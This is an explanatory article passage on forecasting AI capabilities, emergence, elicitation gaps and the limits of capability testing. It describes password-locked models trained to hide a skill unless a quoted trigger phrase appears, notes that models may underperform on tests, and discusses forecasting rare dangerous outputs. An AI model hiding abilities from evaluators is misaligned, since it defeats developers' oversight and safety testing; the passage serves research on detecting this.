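The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues measured loss instead of accuracy, which suggests that scoring rules don't explain everything. Their results also count against fixed thresholds, because some networks succeeded at much smaller sizes than most did. There were still minimum sizes, since successful runs appeared suddenly once the networks had three layers, or two attention heads per layer.

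Training large language models hundreds of times was too expensive, so researchers took Qwen2.5 models, erased the final layers, and retrained each model from 80 random starts on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU questions, the runs of the 500-million-parameter model split into two groups. One group scored near zero because it had not learned to answer in the right format, and the other scored at least the 25% expected from guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reliably scored around that level or above. The general training loss showed no such split, so two runs could look equally good to a developer watching the loss even if only one could do the task. It is unknown whether full-scale training is this sensitive to luck.

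### Abrupt, predictable and useful

The two sides often misunderstand each other because they mix up three questions, one of which is whether the change is abrupt. Much of the apparent suddenness in GPT-3's arithmetic came from counting an answer as correct only if every digit was right. The changes seen with induction heads, grokking and Gu's biographies are abrupt even when measured by the loss. Nobody has checked most of the 137 abilities in Wei's list closely enough to say which group they belong to.

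Another question is whether anyone could have predicted the change. A sudden change can be predictable, as when a thermometer shows that water is about to boil, and a skill can improve gradually without anyone predicting it if nobody has thought to measure it. Schaeffer's formula suggests that a developer could track the accuracy of single tokens in small models and predict when whole answers will start to be correct. But the paper applied the formula to models that already existed, and small errors in p greatly change the result. Wei and colleagues could see the loss improving before the scores did, but they could not tell from it at what model size the scores would rise sharply.

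Some researchers consider this debate beside the point. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), as described by Berti and colleagues, would call an ability emergent only if a simpler description of the network's internal workings explains it, as the circle does for clock arithmetic. The philosopher Vladimír Havlík argues in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) that what matters is that the abilities belong to the whole network and cannot be derived from its individual units. Both are reasonable uses of the word, but an ability could be emergent in either sense and still appear gradually, with plenty of warning.

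The jump can matter to people who use the model even if its accuracy on individual tokens improved smoothly. Someone adding up an invoice needs every digit to be right, and a program with one wrong character may not run at all. For them, a model that goes from 1% to 77% has gone from useless to useful. The same is true of harmful uses, such as Claude Mythos Preview's Firefox exploits. An attacker needs the complete exploit, so exact match is the right measure of the danger, but developers are more likely to foresee it if they use a measure that gives partial credit.

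## Can abilities be forecast before training?

The most direct test of whether abilities can be forecast is to write down a prediction before training and compare it with the result. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported one successful forecast and one task on which GPT-4 reversed the trend seen in smaller models.

The success was on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's pass rate, the share of its programs that work, using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It used the formula

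average of −log(pass rate) = α / Cᵏ

where C is training compute and the constants α and k come from fitting the smaller models. Suppose, for example, that the average halves with each tenfold increase in compute. If a small model's average is 2.4, a model with 1,000 times the compute would have an average of 0.3, and its typical pass rate would be 74% instead of 9%.

Taking logarithms makes a rise from 1% to 2% count as much as one from 40% to 80%, so weak models can still show a clear trend. But OpenAI could fit the formula only to problems that every small model solved at least once in many attempts. So it forecast how much more reliable an existing ability would become, which is easier than forecasting that a new one will appear.

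The misleading trend was on Hindsight Neglect, the contest task on which larger models did worse until GPT-4 got every question right. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that the task is hard because, in the prompt's solved examples, every good bet wins and every bad bet loses, so a model can easily conclude that it should judge a bet by its outcome instead of its odds. The final question describes a good bet that lost or a bad bet that won.

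### From compute to loss to score

Forecasting a score directly from model size and data tends to work badly. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) used a two-step method instead. They trained 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and used them to forecast the scores of two larger models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

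The first step predicts the loss on the correct answers to a benchmark's questions, using a scaling law with separate terms for the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

The second step converts that loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here b is the score from guessing, a is the most the score can rise above b, k sets how steep the curve is, and L₀ is the loss at its midpoint. With the invented values b = 0.25, a = 0.75, k = 8 and L₀ = 0.8, a loss that falls in equal steps from 1.2 to 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 gives accuracies of 28%, 38%, 63% and 87%. An error in the forecast loss causes a larger error in the forecast accuracy where the curve is steeper. If the forecast loss is 0.8 and the true loss is 0.75, the forecast accuracy is 7 points too low. If the forecast loss is 1.2 and the true loss is 1.15, it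 is only about 1 point too low.

The small models together used less than 1% of the compute of the two large ones, and the 13-billion-parameter model used about 200 times as much compute as the largest small model. On four of the eight benchmarks, including MMLU, the forecasts for both large models were within 2 points of the actual accuracy. The average error over all eight was about 4 points, compared with more than 30 when the researchers predicted accuracy in a single step. The forecasts were least accurate on school science questions, where the first step had overestimated the loss.

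Bhagia and colleagues also made the task easier to forecast. In the usual version of MMLU, the model sees all the options and answers with a letter, which models cannot do until they have several billion parameters. The researchers instead measured how likely the model was to continue the question with each option, and counted the most likely one as its answer. This measure improves steadily even in small models. It avoids the sudden jump in scores on the usual version, but their method would not have predicted when that jump would happen. They also left out two benchmarks because the results were too noisy.

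### Why multiple-choice scores resist prediction

Rylan Schaeffer, who had argued that scoring rules create many apparent jumps in ability, later looked for where predictability is lost. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues tracked individual questions from 12 multiple-choice benchmarks across five model families.

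On a benchmark of hard science questions, the probability that models assigned to the correct answer, out of everything they might write, rose with training compute, with a correlation above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Dividing that probability by the total probability of the listed options, as a multiple-choice test in effect does, cut the share of questions with such a high correlation to about 40%. Converting the result to right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

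The score is hard to forecast because the probabilities of the wrong options also change as models grow. Suppose that a small model gives the correct option a probability of 2% and a tempting wrong one 1%, and that a larger model gives them 4% and 6%. The correct option has become twice as likely, but the larger model chooses the wrong one. To forecast the score, a developer would also need to predict the probabilities of particular wrong options, which Schaeffer and colleagues think may be possible. They also found that the Brier score, which had smoothed out LaMDA's jumps in the earlier work, does not restore predictability.

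Scaling laws for benchmark scores often fail. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved in the regular way that such laws assume. On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped, varied too much to judge, or showed no trend.

Small changes in the set-up also changed the results. On one benchmark, models trained on one collection of web text seemed to improve faster than those trained on another, but the order reversed when the researchers measured loss on code instead of web pages. Scores on a common-sense test rose and fell in one study but followed a predictable trend in another, which used a different number of answer options.

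Lourie, Hu and Cho's figure of 39% counts only tasks whose scores follow a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, so it isn't the share of abilities that any method could forecast. They count a task as a failure if its score stays flat and then climbs along an S-curve, but Bhagia and colleagues' method can fit such curves. However, a developer has to know in advance which kind of curve a task will follow, and the small models' scores may all lie on the flat part of the curve.

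### Using other developers' models

A single developer rarely trains enough models to see clearly how ability changes with scale. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead pooled 77 public models from 21 families. Some families get much more out of the same amount of compute than others, so the paper compared models by what they could do rather than by compute.

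They collected each model's scores on eight standard benchmarks and used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the main ways in which a set of measurements varies, to reduce them to three numbers. These captured about 97% of the variation between models. The first, a kind of general ability, accounted for nearly 80% alone, and the other two mostly reflected reasoning and programming. A fitted S-curve then turned the three numbers into a forecast for a different task:

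score = σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)

where S₁ to S₃ are the model's three numbers and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the formula for ability and tendency.

Ruan and colleagues usually fitted the curve to 47 models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, then tested it on 30 stronger ones. It accurately predicted scores on four BIG-bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words. For the arithmetic tasks, they had to cut the compute limit to a quarter of its usual level because many of the weaker models already had nearly perfect scores. They also published their formulas in May 2024, and the predictions held up well when they checked them that September against 20 newly released models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

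The method also predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps, using results from models that scored more than 10 points lower. Programming skill was an important part of that forecast.

However, the formula needs the new model's scores on the standard benchmarks, so someone has to train it first. Within one family of models, the three numbers rise steadily with the logarithm of compute, so a developer could forecast them before training, but any error in that forecast would carry over into the final prediction. Kearns adds that choosing the numbers to capture as much variation as possible makes them less suitable for predicting new tasks. The method is therefore most useful for estimating an existing model's score on a test that nobody has run on it.

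### Bringing a jump forward

Forecasting is hardest when every existing model scores no better than chance on a task. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning a model on such a task makes scores start to rise earlier, and that using more examples makes them rise earlier still. They used this to estimate when a model would be able to do the task from a prompt alone.

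They took copies of a 3-billion-parameter model saved at different points in pretraining and fine-tuned each on varying numbers of examples. For each number of examples D, they looked for E, the pretraining loss at which scores start to rise, and fitted

E(D) = k × (log D)ᵅ + C

The researchers then reduced D to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt, and the resulting value of E was their forecast. They checked it against models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, whose scores do rise sharply.

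The forecasts were within 0.1 of the true loss on all four benchmarks, and several were much closer. A margin of 0.1 is fairly generous, since by Kaplan and colleagues' formula, lowering a loss of 1.8 by that much takes about three times as much compute. To see how early the method worked, the researchers discarded the later copies of the small model. They could still predict the start of improvement from models with less compute than the first successful one: 4.3 times less for MMLU, 3.9 for GSM8K, 2.3 for a grammar test and 1.9 for a test of common sense.

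Snell and colleagues acknowledge that these distances are far smaller than the factor of 1,000 for GPT-4's programming, but OpenAI was extending a curve that had already begun to rise. Snell and colleagues also tried their method on a hard programming benchmark that all three Llama 2 models almost completely failed. They forecast that scores would begin to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 billion to 500 billion. The forecast remains untested because the largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion parameters.

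The researchers do not know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out a latent capability. If the capability is already there, the method is also a form of elicitation, and the developer should worry about what the current model can do as well as what the next one will do.

### Very small models and single training runs

Two papers from 2026 reduce the compute needed for forecasting or make forecasts more precise, but only with very small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested the laws on a model with 268 million. Earlier researchers had found models this small unreliable for fitting scaling laws. The paper attributes this to poorly chosen training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. When the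 researchers tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could see no scaling law. With 64 they could see one, but they needed 256 for accurate predictions.

These laws predict loss, and even for loss, small errors grow when developers extrapolate far. To draw conclusions about abilities, the paper relies on an earlier finding that models trained on the same data have the same abilities once they reach the same loss. A developer could use this to predict that two designs will end up equally capable, but not to predict what either will be able to do.

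Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, predicts when the copying ability of induction heads will appear during a particular training run. A network needs a simpler component that attends to the previous token before induction heads can form, so Howe used the appearance of that component as an early sign.

Howe trained 30 two-layer networks on an artificial language, with the same settings but different random starts. The alarm came a median of 975 steps before the ability, about 15% of the way through training. Overall loss was as good as the alarm at ranking the runs by when the ability would appear, but it gave only 50 steps' warning. Howe used half the runs to set a forecast window 300 steps wide, and the ability appeared within it in all 15 of the others. The same rule succeeded in 10 of 10 runs with a wider network and 9 of 10 with a different artificial language.

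Howe also tried to make the alarm fail. In a language where attending to the previous token was useful for reasons other than copying, the alarm went off in all 10 networks that had been prevented from learning to copy. Adding a check for the first signs of copying removed these false alarms. Changing the learning rate or the batch size (the amount of text used for each update) more than doubled the warning time, so the alarm does not always come the same number of steps in advance.

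Forecasts like these come after training has begun, but early enough for a developer to stop training or add tests. To make one, the developer needs to know both the ability and the component that precedes it. For most abilities of large models, nobody knows what that component would be.

### Forecasting the whole field

Other forecasters track the best result available at each date rather than individual models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, does this with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The tasks are mostly in software.

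Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported on 20 November that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. If the horizon is H₀ today and doubles every T months, then after t months it will be

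H = H₀ × 2^(t/T)

A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the older long-run estimate of 7 months. A forecaster who started from one hour in March 2025 and used the older rate would have expected about 7 hours by November 2026, roughly a quarter of what METR found, though the comparison is inexact because the tasks changed.

The trend was real, but it had steepened. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a similar speed-up in several other measures, apparently beginning when reasoning models arrived in 2024. It adds that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are hard to check. In early 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that the pace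 would probably slow again in 2026 or 2027. As of METR's November estimate, it had not slowed.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were consistently too high or too low by as much as people usually differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 either way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as those taking 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold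 gains.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, forecast the longest horizon that would be measured by the end of the year. The longest at the time was about 5 hours. Her middle estimate was 24 hours, with a 60% chance of a figure between 15 and 40. Less than two months later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecast much too conservative. METR had few tasks that long, so its 95% interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. November's figure of 27 hours is close to her original estimate, but it comes from harder tasks, so her forecast may still have been too low by the measure she was using.

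In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared a wider range of forecasts with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, were among those who underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

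Todd also underestimated progress, as the experts had. In March 2025 he estimated that existing trends implied a score of 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. Models reached 94% by September. Benchmark scores often follow an S-curve, which is steepest in the middle, so a forecast that gets the timing wrong by only months can miss the score by tens of points. Even so, 62 points is a serious miss for someone who expected faster progress than most people did.

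These results cover one period, in which progress sped up. Anyone who habitually predicts rapid progress would have done well, so the company leaders' success is only modest evidence that they can forecast well. The misses show that extending a trend can predict the right direction and still leave too little time to prepare. For example, Epoch AI estimated that Claude Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend in hacking skill.

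### An ability needs a measurement before it can have a trend

All of these methods require someone to choose a task first. OpenAI had programming problems that its small models could sometimes solve, Snell and colleagues had examples for fine-tuning, and METR had tasks that people had timed. Without a task, a forecaster has no scores to extrapolate, even if the loss is falling smoothly.

Even a new measurement shows only what models can do now. METR's first set of tasks mostly took people 8 hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so it had to build longer ones as models improved. In November it also added tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring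 philosophical arguments. METR will need results from later models to estimate how quickly such skills improve, and the doubling time for software may be a poor guide.

Step-by-step prompting shows that forecasting an ability can depend on someone having identified it first. Using only models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2, Ruan and colleagues could predict how much the technique would help much stronger models with school maths problems. The benefit had once seemed to appear only at around 100 billion parameters, but they found that it followed a smooth curve. They did this in 2024, nearly four years after AI Dungeon players had shown that it was worth asking a model for its working. Before the players' discovery, no one had the scores needed to plot the curve.

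## How much do tests miss?

Most forecasts of ability start from test scores, but a score shows only what a model did in one set-up. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test shows and what the model could do with better elicitation. Researchers can't measure the whole gap because they don't know what the best possible elicitation would achieve, but they can compare weaker and stronger elicitation methods on the same model.

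### From a plain prompt to fine-tuning

Testers usually try cheap methods first and then more expensive ones.

| Method | What the tester does | What it can bring out |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | Asks as an ordinary user would | Abilities that nobody had thought to ask for |
| Solved examples | Shows a few questions with answers | Skills hidden by a misunderstood task or the wrong answer format |
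| Step-by-step prompting | Gets the model to write its working | Solutions that take several steps |
| Repeated sampling | Collects many answers and picks one, by vote or with a checker | Skills that the model shows only occasionally |
| Tools and agent software | Lets the model run programs, search the web and react to the results | Long tasks, exact calculation, use of current information |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further on examples or rewards | Skills that its usual habits or safety training conceal |

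Agent software, often called a scaffold, is an ordinary program that gives the model a task, carries out the action the model chooses, returns the result and repeats. Fine-tuning is the hardest method to interpret because a large enough training run can teach a skill the model never had. If the model succeeds at a difficult task after training on only a handful of examples, that suggests it already had the skill, since so few examples can hardly teach it.

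How hard testers should try to draw out a model's abilities depends on which users they are worried about. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that malicious users differ in technical skill, expert knowledge and computing budget. Testing with a method that costs thousands of dollars per task gives little evidence of what an amateur could do.

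Some failures will remain whatever the tester tries, and METR (2024) published guidelines for handling them. Testers practise on one set of tasks and then run the model on another, sorting its failures into three groups. Spurious failures, such as a bug in the agent software or a refusal on ethical grounds, have easy fixes, so testers should fix them even in the final test or count the run as a success. Real failures, such as misunderstanding a tricky technical idea, have no obvious fix, so testers should try to overcome them on the practice tasks but leave them unfixed in the final test. The rest are tradeoffs, where a fix for one task may harm another. For example, checking every step reduces mistakes but may use up the model's budget.

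At the end, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to prove them wrong. METR described its guidelines as informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

### Measuring the gap in training compute

A gain of 10 points on a maths test is hard to compare with a gain of 10 points on a test of general knowledge. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, convert both into extra training compute. They take a model trained with compute C and find its score with the new method applied. Then they estimate C′, the compute that a similar model would need to reach the same score without the method:

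compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

One of their cases is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and other tools. Its pretraining took about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP, and the fine-tuning added only about 0.1%. On benchmarks of factual knowledge, maths and questions about dates, Toolformer beat GPT-3, which had taken about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train. The gain on those benchmarks is therefore at least

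(3.1 × 10²³) / (1.5 × 10²²) ≈ 21

On translation, Toolformer showed no significant gain, although translation software was among its tools.

Davidson and colleagues estimate a gain of about 9 for step-by-step prompting on school maths problems, because it improved the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM more than scaling up to 540 billion parameters did. Most of the methods they reviewed had gains above 5, and some exceeded 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, but running an enhanced model can take much more compute than before. Choosing the best of 100 answers with a trained checker gave a gain above 26 on a maths benchmark, but used about 200 times as much compute per answer.

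Davidson and colleagues based these rough estimates on other people's published results. The definition assumes that developers trained both models with the best balance of size and data, and GPT-3 fell well short of that, as Chinchilla later showed. A better-balanced model could have matched GPT-3 with less compute, which would lower Toolformer's gain. But Toolformer beat GPT-3 rather than equalling it, so the true gain could also be higher. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from step-by-step prompting in more recent models. A gain of 20 on one benchmark doesn't make a model as useful overall as one trained with 20 times the compute, since extra training improves a much wider range of skills.

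### Large gaps and small ones

How much a test misses depends heavily on how good the first attempt to draw out the model's abilities was. In an experiment published alongside its guidelines, METR (2024) gave versions of GPT-4 195 tasks that involved using a computer or answering hard questions. The pretrained model completed 5% of them, and the version fine-tuned by OpenAI completed 30% with the same simple agent software. METR then added better tools and a second model that chose among eight possible actions at each step. This raised the score to 38%, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. Two publicly available agent programs did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one. Most of the improvement came from OpenAI training the model to follow instructions and use tools competently.

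A security test of GPT-4 Turbo missed far more. In the original version, the model exploited only 5% of memory flaws of a common type. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) note in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that new agent software from a project called Naptime raised this to 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several.

The choice of software can still change a strong model's test score. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models with three agent programs on GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files. On the harder of two levels, the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 varied by 28 percentage points between programs when runs affected by a software fault were excluded, and by 14 points when those runs were counted as failures. GPT-5.5 varied by only about 6 points. Starace had predicted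 that the strongest models would depend least on the software, but Opus 4.7 had the largest gap of the five on the harder level when the faulty runs were excluded. The simplest program also had different tools from the other two, which may explain some of the difference.

METR (2026) found no such effect when it compared its own agent software with Claude Code and Codex, the programming products that Anthropic and OpenAI build around their models. Claude Opus 4.5 did not have a clearly longer time horizon in Claude Code, nor did GPT-5 in Codex. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed the result. Both products are designed for users who check in during the work, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes addressed a user who wasn't there. The comparison suggests that METR had not overlooked an easy improvement, but two good programs can get the same score and both fall short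 of what the model could do.

The most extensive recent measurements concern how long a model may work and how many answers it may submit. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks. They let each model use far more tokens than usual and submit up to 999 answers. In half the runs, they told the model whether each answer was correct.

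| Benchmark | Usual limit, in tokens | New limit | Points gained from the higher limit | Points gained from more submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
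| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The two columns of gains overlap, so adding them would count some gains twice. The gain on Terminal-Bench looks small partly because the new limit was only about 1.4 times the old one. At the same rate, a tenfold increase would add about 9 points, nearly as much as on FrontierMath. Scores on HealthBench leveled off, since a limit more than 600 times higher made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figure is imprecise because McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 of its problems and the gain varied widely between models.

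A model got credit if any of its submissions was correct, even if it later replaced that submission with a wrong one. The scores therefore show what a model can produce for someone who can recognise the right answer. An attacker can run an exploit to see whether it works, but a patient usually can't tell which of several diagnoses is correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, extra submissions added 25 points when the model was told whether it was right, and 9 points when it wasn't told.

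Newer models usually reached higher scores at large token budgets, so a fixed low limit can hide progress. McFadyen and colleagues also drew on the AI Security Institute's tests of ten models on 71 security puzzles. All ten were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens.

### Hiding an ability to see whether testers can find it

Comparing test methods shows how much more a better one finds, but measuring what they all miss requires a model whose hidden abilities researchers already know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made such models by training them to perform well only when the prompt contained a password.

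For the programming version, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write good code when a password, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", appeared before and after the problem. Without the password, the model imitated the poor code of a much weaker 1-billion-parameter model. The researchers locked other models in the same way on competition maths, explaining mistakes in code, and MMLU's multiple-choice questions. They then tried to recover the hidden skill by fine-tuning each model without the password, and compared the result with the model's score when it had the password.

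| What the testers had | How much they recovered |
|---|---|
| Good solutions to programming or maths problems | Nearly all; a single solution was often enough for most of it |
| Good explanations of mistakes in code | Much of it after few examples, but well short of the score with the password |
| Correct answers to MMLU questions | Nearly all, after a few hundred examples |
| Solutions from a mediocre model | Often far less, however many there were |
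| No solutions, only a way to mark answers right or wrong | Most of it for programming and code explanations, but little for maths when the visible skill was very poor |

Fine-tuning on one area of maths unlocked the others. A model locked on both programming and maths could recover both skills after training on only one, even when each had its own password. But fine-tuning on a subject the researchers had never locked left the other subjects mostly locked, so testers need examples close to the ability they suspect the model has.

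Reward-based training failed at maths because the weak imitation almost never produced a correct solution, which left nothing to reward.

These experiments probably make elicitation look easier than it is. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained the strong behaviour directly, so it may have been easier to elicit than a skill that nobody knew about. In a small-scale comparison, networks trained with the lock from the start needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as networks that were locked afterwards. Fine-tuning also cannot reveal what a model could do with a tool it has not been given. A model might also underperform on a test in ways that no password experiment reproduces.

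### What no success in 300 trials means

Suppose a tester gives a model 300 tasks and it fails them all. If its true chance of success on each is p, and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no success in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a model fails all 300 trials of a task, the upper bound on its success rate is about 1%, at 95% confidence. A model that succeeds 1% of the time would still fail all 300 trials about one time in 20. In a million uses, it would succeed about 10,000 times.

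| Trials without a success | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Successes this still allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 |

Even these bounds hold only if the tests resemble real use. Trying 30 tasks ten times each is not equivalent to trying 300 different tasks once, because the model may have no chance on those 30 and a good chance on others. The calculation also doesn't account for users finding better prompts. In 2020, someone could have had GPT-3 answer thousands of multiplication problems directly and calculated a very low upper bound on its success rate. That bound would no longer have applied once players asked the model to show its working.

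### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

Running three million trials is seldom practical, but a failed trial can show more than the fact that it failed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each prompt's chance of producing the behaviour they are looking for, which they call its elicitation probability. Two prompts may both fail in a test, even though one would work once in 10,000 attempts and the other once in 100 million.

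A few unusual prompts carry most of the risk, and a larger set of prompts will contain more extreme ones. Jones and colleagues therefore rank the prompts by elicitation probability, keep the top ten and convert each probability p to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that the highest scores should rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The researchers fit a line to the top ten and extend it. In an invented example, suppose the best of 100 prompts typically works once in 100 million attempts, and the best of 1,000 works once in 10,000. The exponent has halved, from 8 to 4, and the straight line means that it halves again with every further tenfold increase:

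| Number of prompts | Chance that the best one works | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁸ | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | Measured |
| 10,000 | 10⁻² | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹ | Forecast |

A test that samples one answer to each of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly miss the behavior being tested for, but a set of 100,000 prompts would probably include one that produces it a tenth of the time.

Jones and colleagues tried this on Anthropic's models from 2024, using requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, their estimates were within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86% of cases. Across all sample sizes, 72% of estimates were that close, and about a third were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the prompts rather than the top ten, gave estimates that were too low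 72% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence.

To save computing time, most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, although a model could word the same information in many other ways. In a smaller test, the researchers counted any answer containing a key term, which required sampling each prompt at least 100 times. Their forecasts remained fairly accurate. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) offers a more efficient way to estimate each prompt's risk and uses the same branch of statistics to forecast the worst case among untried prompts.

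Many weak prompts can also add up to a large risk. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of working, the chance of at least one success is 63%. All these forecasts assume that the test prompts come from the same source as the real ones. They account for more users, but not for users who learn from their failures and try something new.

### Why absence is harder to show than presence

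A test can prove that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks one. One success is enough to prove the ability, provided the model did not memorise the answer, guess it by luck or exploit a fault in the scoring. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can set a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound, because testers have no principled way to tell when they have elicited everything.

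The usual reply is that developers do not need proof. In Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, a few good examples were often enough to recover a hidden skill, so if thorough fine-tuning fails, the model probably lacks the skill. The strength of this reply depends on how often the method would succeed if the ability were there. Let h be the tester's estimate, before the test, of the chance that the model has the ability, and d the chance that the test would reveal it. After a failed test, the chance that the model has it is

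h(1 − d) / (h(1 − d) + 1 − h)

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has some ability. If a simple prompt would reveal the ability 30% of the time when the model has it, a failed test lowers that chance only to 15%. If fine-tuning would reveal it 95% of the time, a failed test lowers the chance to about 1%. Researchers can estimate these detection rates by hiding abilities in models and then testing for them, but the estimates apply only to abilities like the ones they hid.

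Outsiders may have trouble judging d for themselves. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it relied partly on what OpenAI told it about elicitation and the model's expected abilities.

Barnett and Thiergart accept that fine-tuning may work where people can supply training data, such as examples of known security flaws. It fails for skills beyond any human's, or for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of, because no one can write the examples. Greenblatt and colleagues' results with mediocre solutions suggest the same limit. Training on rewards could sometimes replace the examples, but only if the model already succeeds occasionally and someone can recognise a success.

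For deliberate misuse, Barnett and Thiergart say testers need to be better than attackers at bringing out dangerous abilities, but don't have to find everything the model could do. A developer may manage this while it controls the model, since its staff can fine-tune the model and use versions without safety training. If someone steals the parameters or the developer publishes them, attackers can use the same methods and keep trying long after the testers have stopped.

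## The comparison with drugs whose effects were found late

Drug regulators also rely on tests that cannot rule out unknown effects. A clinical trial can show that a medicine relieves pain, but not that it does nothing else, and doctors have discovered important effects of some drugs decades after they went on sale. Several lawyers, researchers and officials have therefore proposed regulating AI models much like medicines.

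### How a drug gets effects nobody intended

Most drugs work by attaching to a particular protein in the body, called the target, and changing what it does. A side effect is any effect other than the one the doctor wants, and some side effects are useful. They arise either because the drug also attaches to other proteins, which causes off-target effects, or because the target does different jobs in different parts of the body.

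Aspirin blocks an enzyme that helps make prostaglandins, substances involved in pain, fever and inflammation. *Variability in the Responsiveness to Low-Dose Aspirin* explains that the same enzyme helps make thromboxane in platelets, the blood cells that start clots. Thromboxane makes platelets clump, so aspirin taken for a headache also makes blood clot less easily.

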